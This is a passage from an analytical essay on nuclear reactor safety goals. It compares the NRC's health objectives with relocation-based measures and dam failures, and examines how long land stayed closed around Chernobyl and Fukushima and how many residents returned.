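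The NRC uses two numerical objectives to judge whether plants meet these goals. For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death (death soon after a very large radiation dose) should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Guidance for new designs turns these into limits of 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for fatal cancer, which imply background risks of one in 2,000 a year for fatal accidents and one in 500 a year for fatal cancer. The NRC thought 0.1% was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern about it.

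Neither objective limits the total number of deaths. The cancer objective was meant to cover the risk to society, but Roh, Bier and colleagues (2015), in *Development of a Societal-Risk Goal for Nuclear Power Safety*, point out that it divides the expected deaths by the local population, which makes it another limit on individual risk. About 130,000 people live within 10 miles of one reactor site they studied on the eastern coast, and about 5,600 live within 10 miles of another in the inland South. Both plants would meet the objective at its limit of 2 cancer deaths per million people a year, even though the coastal plant could then cause one death every four years and the southern plant one every 90 years. The NRC's advisory committee complained in 1983 that the objective gave companies no incentive to build in remote places.

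The committee's 1980 proposal would have limited total deaths per unit of electricity. Its target was fewer than two cancer deaths per 10 TWh. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for the same output. The NRC did not include a limit of this kind in its final goals.

The NRC left land out of its safety goals on purpose. In 1985 a group of senior staff recommended excluding any loss of farmland, water, burial grounds and parks beyond their economic value, because such losses were hard to quantify. In 2000 the staff acknowledged that a goal for contaminated land would make clear that such contamination mattered, but advised against one because their models of contamination far from a plant were too weak. The 1986 statement does mention contaminated property as one reason to prevent severe core damage. After Fukushima, the commissioners turned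 down a study of rule changes, although most of the advisory committee supported it. The goals were still the same in August 2025.

### How evacuation can satisfy a cancer goal

Bier and colleagues, who are nuclear engineers and risk analysts, argue in a 2014 study of relocation that the goals miss the main harm of a modern reactor accident. If radiation deaths were the only test, they argue, someone could call Fukushima's performance satisfactory, but few people would call it satisfactory for Japanese society. They add that a government can meet almost any goal for cancer deaths by moving enough people.

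To see why, suppose that after every accident the government moves everyone who would otherwise receive more than 50 mSv over 50 years, a level that appears in American guidelines. By the conventional estimate, 50 mSv gives a person a 0.25% chance of a fatal cancer. Even if everyone within 10 miles received that much, the plant would meet the cancer objective as long as

accident frequency × 0.0025 ≤ 2 in a million a year.

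A reactor could therefore have such an accident once every 1,250 years and still meet the objective. The United States has about 95 power reactors, so if all of them had accidents at this rate, the area around one would have to be evacuated about every 13 years. If the government halved the dose at which it moved people, accidents could be twice as frequent without breaching the objective, but each would empty a larger area.

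Mubayi and Youngblood (2021) conclude in *Reevaluating the Current U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Safety Goals* that accidents like Fukushima would satisfy the NRC's health goals however likely they were, provided people evacuate. This is true for prompt deaths, because nobody who has left can receive a fatal dose. It is slightly overstated for cancer, because people who stay or return still receive some radiation. In practice, the NRC relies on a separate objective for the frequency of severe core damage to keep such accidents much rarer than the health goals require.

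### Counting the people who have to move

Bier and colleagues proposed a safety goal based on the number of people relocated. They simulated several accidents at each of three pressurised water reactors and two boiling water reactors, at sites that ranged from thinly populated to crowded. The accidents all begin with a loss of power. In the mildest, batteries keep some equipment working for several hours. In a more serious one, the batteries fail too. The most severe accident at the pressurised water reactors also breaks a tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive material bypass the containment.

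The simulations used weather from one day near the middle of each month in 2011 and 2012, and each accident started at a random time. A computer model followed the plume for 25 miles. Combining the resulting map of doses with census data for each block gave the number of people above the American relocation level. The table gives the range for each accident, leaving out the lowest and highest 5% of results. The populations come from Roh and colleagues.

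| Site | People within 20 miles | Power lost, batteries working | Power and batteries lost | Most severe accident modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern seashore | 441,000 | 0 to 20,000 | 30,000 to 400,000 | 300,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Midwest inland | 192,000 | 0 to 10,000 | 8,000 to 200,000 | 40,000 to 500,000 |
| Midwest lakeshore | 79,000 | 0 to 300 | 20 to 30,000 | 200 to 100,000 |
| Eastern river | 481,000 | 0 to 70,000 | 0 to 60,000 | 0 to 80,000 |
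| Southern inland | 23,000 | 0 to 60 | 0 to 70 | 0 to 80 |

The number of people displaced depends heavily on the site. The most severe accident at the southern site would displace at most a few dozen families in nearly all weather conditions, while the most severe accident at the seashore site could displace a million people. These sites would differ little when measured against the NRC's health objectives. Slightly more people live within 20 miles of the river site than of the seashore site, but the river site's worst case would displace far fewer, probably because only a third as many live within 10 miles.

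Worse accidents than these are possible. Bier and colleagues left out one in which reactor water escapes through a pipe that bypasses the containment, because the release might be large enough to cause radiation sickness and they wanted to study relocation alone. On the other hand, they assumed that operators would fail to use portable pumps and generators that might limit the damage, and their model may slightly overestimate how much material escapes and how fast.

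The amount of caesium released is an imperfect guide to how many people an accident would displace. According to Roh and colleagues, the mildest accident would release about 63 TBq of caesium-137 from a pressurised water reactor, below the 100 TBq that several regulators treat as a large release. In bad weather at the seashore site, up to 20,000 people would still have to move.

The simplest version of the proposed goal would cap the expected number of people relocated. At the seashore site, the most severe accident has an estimated frequency of between 1 and 8 in 10 million a year and would typically displace about 700,000 people, so it adds between 0.07 and 0.56 expected relocations a year to the plant's total. Such a small average obscures the possibility that a million people might have to leave at once, so Bier and colleagues also suggest giving extra weight to large relocations. The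 goal could also limit a weighted sum of deaths and relocations, with a death counting for much more.

A plant could begin to fail a safety goal based on the number of people relocated only because more people had moved nearby. The population within 10 miles of American nuclear plants grew by more than half in 30 years, and at 12 of 65 sites it more than doubled. The count would also leave out people who might later have wanted to live on land that has few residents now.

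Like the area of closed land, the number of people displaced depends on the dose at which the government moves people. In the worst weather shown for the seashore site, raising that dose from 20 to 30 mSv would keep about 500,000 people in their homes and cause roughly 650 more cancer deaths. Keeping the existing guideline of 20 mSv would therefore displace about 800 more people for each cancer death prevented. Whether that does more good than harm depends on how relocation affects them.

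### Two plants with the same expected deaths

The choice of measure can change how safe a plant appears. In a made-up example, plant East has an explosion once in 1,000 years on average. It kills 10 people, and the neighbours are home the next day. Plant West has an accident once in 10,000 years on average, which kills 100 people and displaces 100,000 for decades. Both plants cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, but only West causes long-term displacement.

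| Measure | East | West | Safer plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 0.01 | 0.01 | Neither |
| Chance of a fatal accident in 50 years | 5% | 0.5% | West |
| Deaths in one accident | 10 | 100 | East |
| Expected deaths a year, with extra weight for large accidents | 0.016 | 0.025 | East |
| Expected number of people displaced a year | 0 | 10 | East |

The extra weight in the fourth row comes from the NRC advisory committee's 1980 proposal, which raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. Ten deaths then count as about 16, and 100 as about 251. The committee wanted to give companies a reason to reduce the size of the worst accidents as well as the average toll.

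Suppose West's owner makes an accident there ten times less likely. West's expected deaths fall to 0.001 a year, a tenth of East's, and the expected number of people displaced falls to one a year. Anyone who counts only expected deaths should strongly prefer West. But an accident there would still kill 100 people and empty a district, so someone who cares most about the worst case would still choose East.

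These two people could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether a plant is safe. Calling a plant safe means claiming that certain harms are unlikely enough, and they have different harms in mind. This matters when a company replaces one technology with another. East's owner may have decades of records on pressure valves, blast walls and the distance to the nearest house. If the company replaces East with a plant like West, those records are good evidence about explosions but almost no evidence about whether the containment would hold after a core melt, how much caesium might escape or how long the district would stay closed. The company needs new evidence because the new plant fails in a different way, even if the expected number of deaths is lower.

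A town that replaces a coal station with a reactor can expect far fewer deaths, since coal kills hundreds of times as many people per TWh as nuclear power. But its residents also take on a small chance of having to leave, which they did not face with the coal station. Residents who ask about that chance may already understand the death rates.

### Whether one scale could cover every harm

An economist might reply that the table only needs a price for each death and each relocation. The rows could then be added together and the plants ranked by total harm.

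Denning and Mubayi (2017), in *Insights into the Societal Risk of Nuclear Power Plant Accidents*, expressed the harm from reactor accidents in money and compared it with the harm from other disruptive events in the United States, such as hurricanes. They used a curve of the yearly chance of a loss above each amount, which shows rare, very large losses that an average would hide. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016) ranks 216 nuclear accidents and incidents by cost in dollars, and estimates an even chance of another event at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years.

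Cost in dollars has some advantages over the measures it would replace. *Of disasters and dragon kings* compares it with the amount of radiation released and with the International Nuclear Event Scale, the industry's standard rating. That scale stops at level 7, so Chernobyl and Fukushima have the same rating, although Chernobyl released about five times as much caesium-137. Cost has no upper limit, and it can also include lost homes, farms and work.

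But somebody still has to decide how many relocations are as bad as one death. Call that number *n*. After West's improvement, the yearly harm in units of one death is 0.01 for East and

0.001 + 1/*n*

for West. The two are equal when *n* is about 111. If it takes more relocations than that to equal a death, West is safer, and if it takes fewer, East is.

Official practice can support either ranking. A government that moves 800 people to prevent one cancer death treats a relocation as no worse than 1/800 of a death, which makes West safer. But Japan's estimates put costs outside the Fukushima plant at a little over $100 billion, or roughly $700,000 for each of the 150,000 people still away after two years. The NRC in effect values preventing a death at about $10 million, so about 14 relocations would equal a death and East would be much safer. The $700,000 is rough because it includes cleaning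 land and compensating people who never moved, but it would have to be nearly eight times too high before West became safer.

Measuring welfare instead of money would stop cheap houses from making the displacement of poor people look less serious, but it would not settle how many relocations equal one death. Suppose an average death takes away 40 years of life. If relocation makes someone's life 5% worse for 20 years, the loss is equivalent to one year of life, and 40 relocations equal a death. If it makes life 1% worse for five years, it takes 800 relocations to equal a death. Both assumptions are plausible enough, but they lead to opposite rankings of East and West.

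Supporters of a common scale can fairly answer that separate limits for deaths and displacement also imply an exchange rate between the two, and that stating the rate lets other people challenge it. But a single total also lets an operator offset a greater chance of emptying a district by preventing deaths elsewhere, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who lose their homes. A single total also doesn't reduce the evidence a company has to provide, because analysts have to estimate deaths and relocations separately before adding them.

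### Dam failures

A dam failure can kill far more people than any reactor accident has, but the land usually returns to use. In August 1975, heavy rain from a typhoon destroyed the Banqiao dam in central China. Our World in Data puts the deaths at 171,000, about 62 times its combined total for Chernobyl and Fukushima. The disaster accounts for 97% of hydropower's deaths since 1965. Without it, hydropower's death rate would be 0.04 per TWh, the same as wind's, instead of 1.3.

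The flood destroyed homes across a huge area but left nothing in the soil that would keep people out for generations. Farmers returned to the plain, and the government had rebuilt the dam by 1993. In 1963, a landslide at Vajont in northern Italy sent a wave over the dam and killed about 2,000 people, most of them residents of Longarone. Survivors and the government rebuilt the town on the same ground.

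People do not always return, even when they can. After the levees failed in New Orleans in 2005, the city lost more than half its population for at least a year. By 2010 it had recovered to about three quarters of its earlier population, according to figures that Bier and colleagues quote. Well over 200,000 people were therefore still away after a year, more than the 150,000 still away from home two years after Fukushima. The flood would count as worse than Fukushima under a goal that counted only people displaced for a year. A regulator would also have to count the years of closure to distinguish a district that people may rebuild from one they may not enter.

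Early warning also does more good below a dam than near a reactor. If everyone downstream leaves in time, people can repair most of the remaining damage, so a strict limit on deaths covers much of the worst harm. After a reactor accident, the caesium stays on the ground even if the evacuation succeeds.

Dams do make land permanently uninhabitable, but mainly when they work as intended. The World Commission on Dams estimated in 2000 that large dams, many of them built for irrigation instead of power, had displaced between 40 and 80 million people. Accident statistics exclude these people, although their homes are under water and they are even less likely to return than most of the people who left the land around Chernobyl.

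## How long land has stayed closed around Chernobyl and Fukushima

The argument for a separate limit on lost land is stronger if the loss is close to permanent. The Chernobyl accident happened 40 years ago and the Fukushima accident 15 years ago. Some of the surrounding land is still too radioactive to live on by almost any standard. Some stays closed because a government chose a strict threshold or never revised an old one. Some has reopened, but most of its former residents have not gone back.

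### How officials draw the boundary

Officials can close land according to its distance from the plant, the amount of radioactive material on the ground, or the dose residents would receive.

Setting the boundary by distance is the quickest method because it needs only a map, and both governments started with it. But a circle doesn't account for how the weather spreads fallout. The 20 km circle around Fukushima Daiichi, about half of which is sea, covered roughly 630 square km of land. It included some places with little fallout and left out much of the contaminated strip to the north-west.

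Deposition, the amount of radioactive material on each square metre, takes longer to map but doesn't depend on guesses about how people live. But the same amount of caesium can give people very different doses. Jensen, Demin and colleagues (1996), in *Intervention Criteria in CIS, Risk Assessments and Non-Radiological Factors in Decision-Making*, reviewed the rules that the Soviet Union and its successor states adopted after Chernobyl. In 1991 about 84,000 Russians lived on land with more than 555 kBq of caesium-137 per square metre, which gave them a legal right to move. Half of them lived in the city of Novozybkov, where the dose was below 1 mSv a year.

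Projected dose is the measure closest to what matters for health, but calculating it requires assumptions. When American officials apply their relocation level of 20 mSv in the first year, they don't account for the shielding that buildings provide, according to EPA's *PAG Manual* (2017). Allowing for normal time indoors reduces the 20 mSv to about 12, and simple cleaning brings it below 10.

Japan also uses 20 mSv a year, but includes the shelter in its calculation. It assumes that people spend eight hours a day outdoors and 16 in a wooden house that blocks 60% of the radiation. A reading of 3.8 microsieverts (thousandths of a mSv) an hour outdoors then gives

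3.8 × (8 + 16 × 0.4) × 365 ≈ 20,000 microsieverts, or 20 mSv, a year.

Without the allowance for the shielding a house provides, a steady 2.3 microsieverts an hour would add up to 20 mSv in a year. Two governments with the same limit can therefore close different amounts of land if only one makes that allowance.

### The standards for leaving and returning

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of experts whose advice most regulators follow, has published guidance on relocation since before the Chernobyl accident. The radiation doses at which the ICRP and several governments advise relocation vary widely.

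| Standard | Dose at which people should move or stay away |
|---|---|
| ICRP, 1984 | Between 50 and 500 mSv in the first year, with the exact level left to governments |
| IAEA, 1994 | Leave at 30 mSv a month and return below 10 mSv a month; resettle permanently if the lifetime dose would exceed 1,000 mSv |
| EPA, 1992 | 20 mSv in the first year, 5 mSv in any later year, or 50 mSv over 50 years |
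| EPA, 2017 | 20 mSv in the first year or 5 mSv in any later year |
| Belarus, 1991 | 5 mSv a year |
| Japan, 2011 | 20 mSv a year, with a long-term aim of 1 mSv |

EPA dropped its 50-year limit because that limit rarely enlarged the area that the other two would close. EPA's *What are the critical changes between the 1992 and 2017 version* adds that the agency wanted to avoid confusion with long-term clean-up goals.

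The IAEA's levels refer to the dose people would avoid by moving, not to a limit on the dose they may receive. Jensen and colleagues report that this distinction caused much confusion after Chernobyl. They calculate that moving someone out when the dose is 20 mSv a year avoids 150 to 300 mSv over the next 70 years, because the yearly dose in contaminated districts halves every five to ten years.

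The ICRP's later advice concerns people who live on contaminated land. In *Application of the Commission's Recommendations to the Protection of People*, Lochard, Bogdevitch and colleagues (2009) advise governments to aim for a dose in the lower part of the range from 1 to 20 mSv a year, and report that past governments typically chose 1 mSv. They let each government decide whether people may stay and at what dose they must leave. They also warn against relying on the average resident's dose, because exposure depends heavily on what each person eats and does.

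The choice of threshold can change the length of a closure by decades. For example, land might at first give a resident 50 mSv a year, with the dose halving every five to ten years.

| Dose at which people may return | Length of closure |
|---|---|
| 20 mSv a year | 7 to 13 years |
| 5 mSv a year | 17 to 33 years |
| 1 mSv a year | 28 to 56 years |

The longer estimates are probably too low, because the dose falls more slowly over time. Even by these estimates, a government that waited for the dose to fall to 1 mSv would keep this land closed about four times as long as one that accepted 20 mSv.

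### How the Chernobyl thresholds tightened

The Soviet rules in force in April 1986 dealt only with the first days after an accident. They set levels for urgent action at an external dose of 250 to 750 mSv, which officials used in deciding to evacuate everyone within 30 km of the reactor. The authorities evacuated Pripyat, a town of 49,000 people 3 km from the reactor, more than 36 hours after the explosion. Within three weeks they had moved about 115,000 people out of the 30 km zone, which covered about 2,800 square km, according to Power Magazine. They resettled another 220,000 from contaminated districts over the following years.

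For people outside the circle, the Soviet government set a limit of 100 mSv for the first year, which it lowered to 30 mSv for the second and to 25 mSv a year for 1988 and 1989. In November 1988 it adopted a lifetime limit of 350 mSv, counted over 70 years from the accident. This averages 5 mSv a year, but people could receive much more in the early years and less later.

Residents and local officials objected, and the Soviet parliament rejected the lifetime limit in April 1990. A year later the government adopted annual levels instead. Below 1 mSv a year it would do nothing, and between 1 and 5 mSv it would try to reduce the dose. Above 5 mSv, Belarus required resettlement, while Russia treated 5 mSv as a limit to bring doses under but did not make relocation compulsory. The 5 mSv level was much stricter than the lifetime limit, because someone receiving that dose in 1991 could expect only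 another 36 to 72 mSv over a lifetime if the annual dose halved every five to ten years.

Belarus also planned to lower its 5 mSv level to 3 mSv in 1993, 2 mSv in 1995 and 1 mSv in 1998, tightening the standard while the danger was falling.

Jensen and colleagues blame political and social pressure for the change, which they say gave the public the false impression that officials had underestimated the danger at first. But the authorities had kept silent about contaminated milk, so people had good reason to distrust any limit that officials called safe.

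The new laws also defined zones by how much caesium was on the ground. Ukraine's law, the Verkhovna Rada's *Про правовий режим території, що зазнала радіоактивного забруднення внаслідок Чорнобильської катастрофи* (1991), sets out the legal regime for contaminated territory. Belarus's current version is *О правовом режиме территорий, подвергшихся радиоактивному загрязнению* (2012).

| Caesium-137 per square metre | Ukraine, 1991 | Belarus, 2012 |
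|---|---|---|
| 37 to 185 kBq | Closer monitoring | People may live there, with periodic monitoring |
| 185 to 555 kBq | Guaranteed right to resettle | Right to resettle |
| 555 to 1,480 kBq | Compulsory resettlement | Resettlement at a later stage |
| Over 1,480 kBq | Compulsory resettlement | Resettlement first |

Both countries put the land evacuated in 1986 into a separate exclusion zone, whatever its caesium level. They also set thresholds for strontium and plutonium, and most zone definitions include dose as well as deposition. In Ukraine, nobody may live permanently in the exclusion zone or the zone of compulsory resettlement, and farming, forestry and building there require special permission.

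Russia's 1991 law defined contaminated land by deposition, with a threshold as low as 37 kBq per square metre. The officially affected population rose from about 100,000 to 2.7 million, although only 105,000 people lived in places where the average dose exceeded 1 mSv a year. Residents of the listed places received payments and other benefits. A 1995 proposal to base the zones on dose would have taken those benefits from 96% of them, and Jensen and colleagues expected local authorities to resist it. From 1993 to 1995, more people moved into the contaminated parts of the Bryansk region than left, partly for the benefits.

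In 1995, a group of Ukrainian experts also proposed relaxing the rules. Under their plan, the government would have considered resettlement only above 20 mSv a year, four times the existing threshold. The country's radiation protection commission and several ministries accepted the plan, but the law as amended in April 1997 still had the old threshold.

### The land around Chernobyl in 2026

The closed area around Chernobyl is now about 70% larger than the original circle drawn in 1986. Ukraine's exclusion zone covers about 2,600 square km, and Belarus keeps another 2,160 square km across the border as the Polesie reserve, according to Adnkronos' *Chernobyl, 40 years after the worst nuclear catastrophe, risks remain* (2026).

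More than 1,000 people, most of them elderly, went back to their villages without permission in the first years. The Ukrainian authorities mostly tolerated them. Frontliner reports that about 25 remained by 2026, and that they dislike the usual name for them, "self-settlers", because they returned to their own homes. The fall in their number is little evidence of radiation's effects, since someone who was 60 in 1986 would be 100 in 2026.

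Outside the exclusion zone, conditions have improved more than the official map suggests. Ukraine measured doses in its listed settlements in 2011 so that it could redraw the boundaries, according to *Dosimetry certification of Ukraine* (2012). ForUm reported that Volodymyr Holosha, then head of the agency that manages the exclusion zone, said most of the 2,293 settlements did not need radiation restrictions. At the start of 2015, Ukraine abolished the mildest zone, which contained more than half of the settlements, as part of a package of spending cuts.

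The government of Belarus must review its list of contaminated settlements at least every five years. It can also return land to farming once crops grown there meet the limits for radioactivity in food. The state pays for lime and potassium fertiliser, which reduce how much caesium plants take up. In the less contaminated parts of the Polesie reserve, staff breed horses, manage some of the forest and keep bees on a trial basis. The hives produce several tons of honey a year, according to China Daily's *SCARRED FOR LIFE* (2026).

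Radiation doses can rise again after falling if people change what they eat. In the worst-affected part of Russia, the average dose from caesium in food fell from 6 mSv in 1986 to 0.5 mSv in 1992. It then at least doubled in some villages, although the caesium in the ground had not increased. After the Soviet economy collapsed, people could no longer afford food from outside, so they kept more cows of their own and ate more wild mushrooms and berries. Mushrooms and berries supplied about two fifths of the dose from food.

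The danger of living in the Chernobyl exclusion zone now would vary greatly from place to place. *Four decades after Chornobyl* (Igarashi, Yoschenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amounts of caesium and strontium in the soil have declined but remain very uneven. Trees take up both and return them to the ground in fallen leaves, so forests recover slowly.

The threshold that keeps the Chernobyl zone empty corresponds to a yearly cancer risk of about one in 10,000, according to the University of Portsmouth. The EPA's risk estimate equates that to a yearly dose of about 1.25 mSv. Land with doses near that threshold would be open under Japan's 20 mSv standard, and even under the 5 mSv level in Ukraine's own law, though land near the reactor might still be closed.

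Ukraine no longer seems to be planning for people to return to most of the zone. In 2016 it made a large part of the zone a nature reserve. That year President Petro Poroshenko also signed a law on how people may use land and water in the emptied zones, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Poroshenko signs law regulating legal regime of territory contaminated after Chornobyl disaster* (2016). Companies have built solar plants there, and the government has proposed sites for small reactors near the former villages of Kopachi and Leliv, according to World Nuclear News' *Potential sites identified for SMRs in Chernobyl exclusion zone*.

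War has added another reason to keep people out of the Chernobyl zone. Russian troops invaded from Belarus, which borders the zone, and occupied it for five weeks in 2022. An expert who has long worked there writes in Baltic Worlds (2026) that the invasion radically changed what people do in the zone. Even if the radiation disappeared, the Ukrainian army would probably not let families settle along that border.

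### Plutonium near the reactor

Plutonium could keep a smaller area closed for far longer than caesium. Unlike caesium, plutonium hardly evaporates from hot fuel, so nearly all the plutonium that escaped at Chernobyl was inside heavy fuel fragments, which mostly fell within the 30 km circle. At Fukushima, where no explosion tore open the fuel, only traces escaped.

Plutonium-239, the main form of plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Ukraine's threshold for compulsory resettlement is 3.7 kBq of plutonium per square metre, 150 times lower than its threshold for caesium. Land with ten times the permitted caesium-137 falls below the threshold after about 100 years of decay, while land with ten times the permitted plutonium-239 would take 80,000 years. Even land only 10% over the plutonium threshold would need more than 3,000 years.

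Under the legal standard, some land will stay closed permanently unless someone removes the soil. The standard is based on how much contamination is in the ground, but plutonium there does little harm to a person standing on it because its radiation can't get through skin. It is dangerous mainly when people breathe in dust, which ploughing, building work or a forest fire can raise. A standard based on the dose people receive might therefore allow careful use of some of this land much sooner.

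The problem will also get slightly worse before it improves, because the shorter-lived plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, which has a half-life of 432 years and is also dangerous to inhale. The amount of americium should keep rising until about 2060. The Ukrainian and Belarusian laws set no threshold for americium.

### How Japan reopened most of its closed land

Between April 2012 and August 2013, the Japanese government replaced its 20 km circle with zones based on dose. Where a resident would receive less than 20 mSv a year, the government prepared to lift the evacuation order. Between 20 and 50 mSv a year, people could visit but not stay overnight. Above 50 mSv a year, where the annual dose might still exceed 20 mSv five years later, the government declared a "difficult-to-return" zone and put up barriers.

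| Date | Land where people may not live |
|---|---|
| August 2013 | About 1,150 square km |
| April 2017 | About 370 square km |
| March 2020 | About 340 square km |
| December 2025 | About 309 square km |

Nearly all the land outside the difficult-to-return zone had reopened within about six years of the Fukushima accident, but progress since then has been slow. A 2017 law let mayors choose parts of the zone for intensive clean-up, and the government had lifted evacuation orders in all of these by November 2023, according to the Japanese Ministry of the Environment's *特定復興再生拠点区域及び特定帰還居住区域の進捗状況* (2026). These areas made up less than a tenth of the zone. In 2025 the government reopened only 26 hectares, including farmland and sites for a composting plant and a wind farm, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*.

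Most of the land still closed around Fukushima no longer exceeds the radiation threshold that closed it. According to Adnkronos' *70 Pct of Fukushima Now Sees Radiation Levels near National Average* (2026), the area of Fukushima Prefecture above 3.8 microsieverts an hour, which corresponds to 20 mSv a year, shrank from 608 square km in 2011 to 7.4 square km in 2025. The closed area is about 40 times as large as the area still above that level.

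However, 8% of Fukushima Prefecture, or about 1,100 of its 13,800 square km, was still above 0.2 microsieverts an hour, which roughly corresponds to Japan's long-term aim of 1 mSv a year on top of natural radiation. The government could have reopened almost all the closed land by 2025 if it had enforced only the 20 mSv limit, but insisting on 1 mSv would have meant keeping more than three times as much land closed as it did.

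There are good reasons to keep land closed even after the reading drops below 3.8 microsieverts per hour. Wide-area surveys can miss small spots with much higher readings. The Japanese government also requires working water, power and roads, progress on decontamination, and talks with residents before it lifts an evacuation order. After years without people, many houses have rotted or been damaged by animals, and the owners may have had them demolished.

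### What decontamination achieved

Workers in the evacuated districts scraped off topsoil, cut back plants and washed roofs and roads. The government measured radiation before and after this work and found that it had fallen by about 60% around houses but only by about a quarter in forests, where workers generally treated only the edges near homes. Some of the drop came from radioactive decay between the two measurements.

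Radioactive decay had a larger effect than decontamination over the whole period. Short-lived caesium-134 initially produced about 70% of the radiation from caesium on the ground at Fukushima. As it decayed, the total fell by roughly 80% by 2025, not counting the effect of rain. Radiation in a garden that measured 19 microsieverts an hour in 2011 would therefore have fallen to 3.8 by 2025 without decontamination, or to about 1.5 if decontamination had also reduced it by 60%.

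Decontamination made this land habitable sooner and brought the dose closer to 1 mSv, but little of the land would otherwise have stayed above 20 mSv for generations. Early on, removing 60% of the caesium lowered the dose as much as waiting about five years. Now that almost all the caesium-134 has decayed, the same work lowers it as much as waiting about 40 years, so cleaning the remaining land could make more difference than cleaning did in 2012.

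The clean-up also created a new closed site. In March 2015, trucks began carrying the soil to a storage facility around the wrecked plant. The facility now holds about 14 million cubic metres on 16 square km of Okuma and Futaba, the two towns where the plant stands. The law requires the government to dispose of the soil outside Fukushima Prefecture by March 2045. In August 2025, the government released a plan that calls for choosing a final site by around 2035.

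That would leave about ten years to move the soil, at 1.4 million cubic metres a year if none of it were reused. Workers brought it in at a similar rate, so the transport is feasible. Finding another prefecture willing to take it is harder. The government hopes to use the cleaner soil, about three quarters of the total, in roads and embankments. If neither plan works, the soil may stay in Okuma and Futaba long after 2045.

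### How many people went back

In early 2026, 17,818 people lived in the reopened areas of the 11 Fukushima municipalities where the government had ordered evacuations. That was equal to 20% of the evacuated areas' population before the accident, which was 88,330, according to Asia News Network's *Reopened municipalities in Japan’s Fukushima lure new residents* (2026). The share of former residents who have returned is lower, because the count includes people who moved in after the accident.

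| Town | When the order was first lifted | Residents in early 2026 | Share of former population | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naraha | September 2015 | 4,436 | 55.4% | Not given |
| Okuma | April 2019 | 1,086 | 9.4% | 748 |
| Futaba | August 2022 | 193 | 2.7% | 104 |

Without the newcomers, Okuma has 338 residents, about 3% of its former population, and Futaba has 89, or just over 1%.

Of the missing 70,500, the government still keeps out at most about 25,000, the number who lived in the difficult-to-return zone before the accident. The other 45,000 or more, nearly two thirds of the total, come from places that have reopened. Some have died since 2011, and most of the others appear to have settled where they went.

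Towns that reopened earlier have generally recovered more of their population, which suggests that long closures discourage people from returning. By the time Futaba reopened, a child who had left at seven was an adult. But Naraha, which reopened earlier, was also less contaminated than Okuma and Futaba, and the wrecked plant is not on its land. People might have avoided the other two towns even if those towns had reopened just as early.

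Practical problems also keep people away. Reopened towns have too little housing. Adnkronos' *15 Years On* (2026) treats medical care as a key condition for return, and the prefecture plans a hospital of about 250 beds in Okuma. Work at the plant will go on for decades. Its owner does not expect to start large-scale removal of melted fuel from one of the reactors until at least 2037, so the official goal of finishing by 2051 is almost impossible to meet. But the plant work and new research institutes also bring in newcomers, and a school in Okuma has attracted families.

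Lochard and colleagues found that, after past accidents, few people wanted to leave contaminated land. People who have spent years elsewhere can also be reluctant to return, because they would have to give up a second home, a second school and often a second job. A threshold that officials see as temporary can therefore permanently change who lives on the land.

Since 2023 the government has let residents' wishes decide much of what happens to the remaining closed land. It cleans the areas around homes whose owners want to return, and expects to start lifting evacuation orders there in stages from the 2026 financial year. In November 2025 Futaba began letting residents visit such homes without a permit, though they can't stay overnight (The Japan Times, 2025). Okuma eased its entry restrictions in June 2026 (Jiji Press, *Fukushima Town Eases Entry Restrictions in Contaminated Areas*, 2026).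 Land where no one asks to return may stay closed even after radiation has fallen far enough for the orders to be lifted.

More than 22,600 people were still counted as evacuees in May 2026, about 82% of them living outside Fukushima prefecture, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). This count is a poor measure of how many people have lost their old home for good, since it includes those who left because of the tsunami or by choice and omits many who have settled permanently elsewhere.

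### How far the losses were irreversible

Most of the land closed around Fukushima was recoverable within a decade. The government reopened about 73% of the area that was closed in 2013, but fewer than one in five former residents live there again. This supports the view that the lasting loss is that of a particular community. Measuring the accident in square kilometres makes it look more reversible than it was for the people who had to leave.

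Chernobyl's zone looks much closer to permanent than Fukushima's, but only partly because of caesium. The release was much larger, and some of the ground also contains plutonium. But Ukraine and Belarus also could not have afforded decontamination on the scale that Japan paid for, and they had less need of the land, since the zone was thinly populated and many of its soils are poor. With the same money and a 20 mSv threshold, they could probably have reopened a good deal of the outer zone by now.

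Chernobyl and Fukushima alone can't show what determines how long land stays closed, because they differ in almost everything that might matter: the size of the release, the soil, the government, the country's wealth and the radiation threshold officials used. Neither country left a comparable district open from the start, so researchers can't directly measure how many people would have stayed if officials had let them. The forty years since Chernobyl are also little more than one half-life of caesium-137. The 1957 explosion of a waste tank at Kyshtym in the Urals, which contaminated land mainly with strontium-90, offers a longer record, but the Soviet government kept the accident secret for decades.

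Pripyat was the largest town emptied by either accident. The simulated accident on the American eastern seashore would displace up to a million people, and the results could be quite different. City land is worth far more, so a government would have stronger reasons to clean it quickly and to accept a higher radiation dose. But it would also have to find homes, jobs and schools for the evacuees while they waited, and fewer of them would be likely to return if they were well resettled.

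## Whether moving people away did more good than harm

If most of the people who left the land around Chernobyl and Fukushima could have stayed at little risk, government policy did more than radiation to close it. Critics of relocation argue that leaving killed many people, while staying would have exposed them to only small doses. However, many of the deaths they cite followed the hurried evacuations around Fukushima in March 2011, not the years of relocation through which the land was lost. A rushed evacuation can be a mistake even where a slower, better-planned move would be sensible.

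### Deaths among patients and care-home residents

Futaba Hospital, 4.6 km from the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had 338 patients when the earthquake struck. Of these, 39 died during the emergency evacuation, according to *Importance of individualized disaster preparedness for hospitalized or institutionalized patients*. Most of them were bedridden or could not move without help. There were too few staff, communications failed and the journey was long. Across three hospitals, 43 patients died immediately after leaving and 17 more within three months, as Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues (2026) report in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters*. The causes included kidney failure and hypothermia. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* attributes the deaths to interrupted medical care, since these patients had not received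 high doses of radiation.

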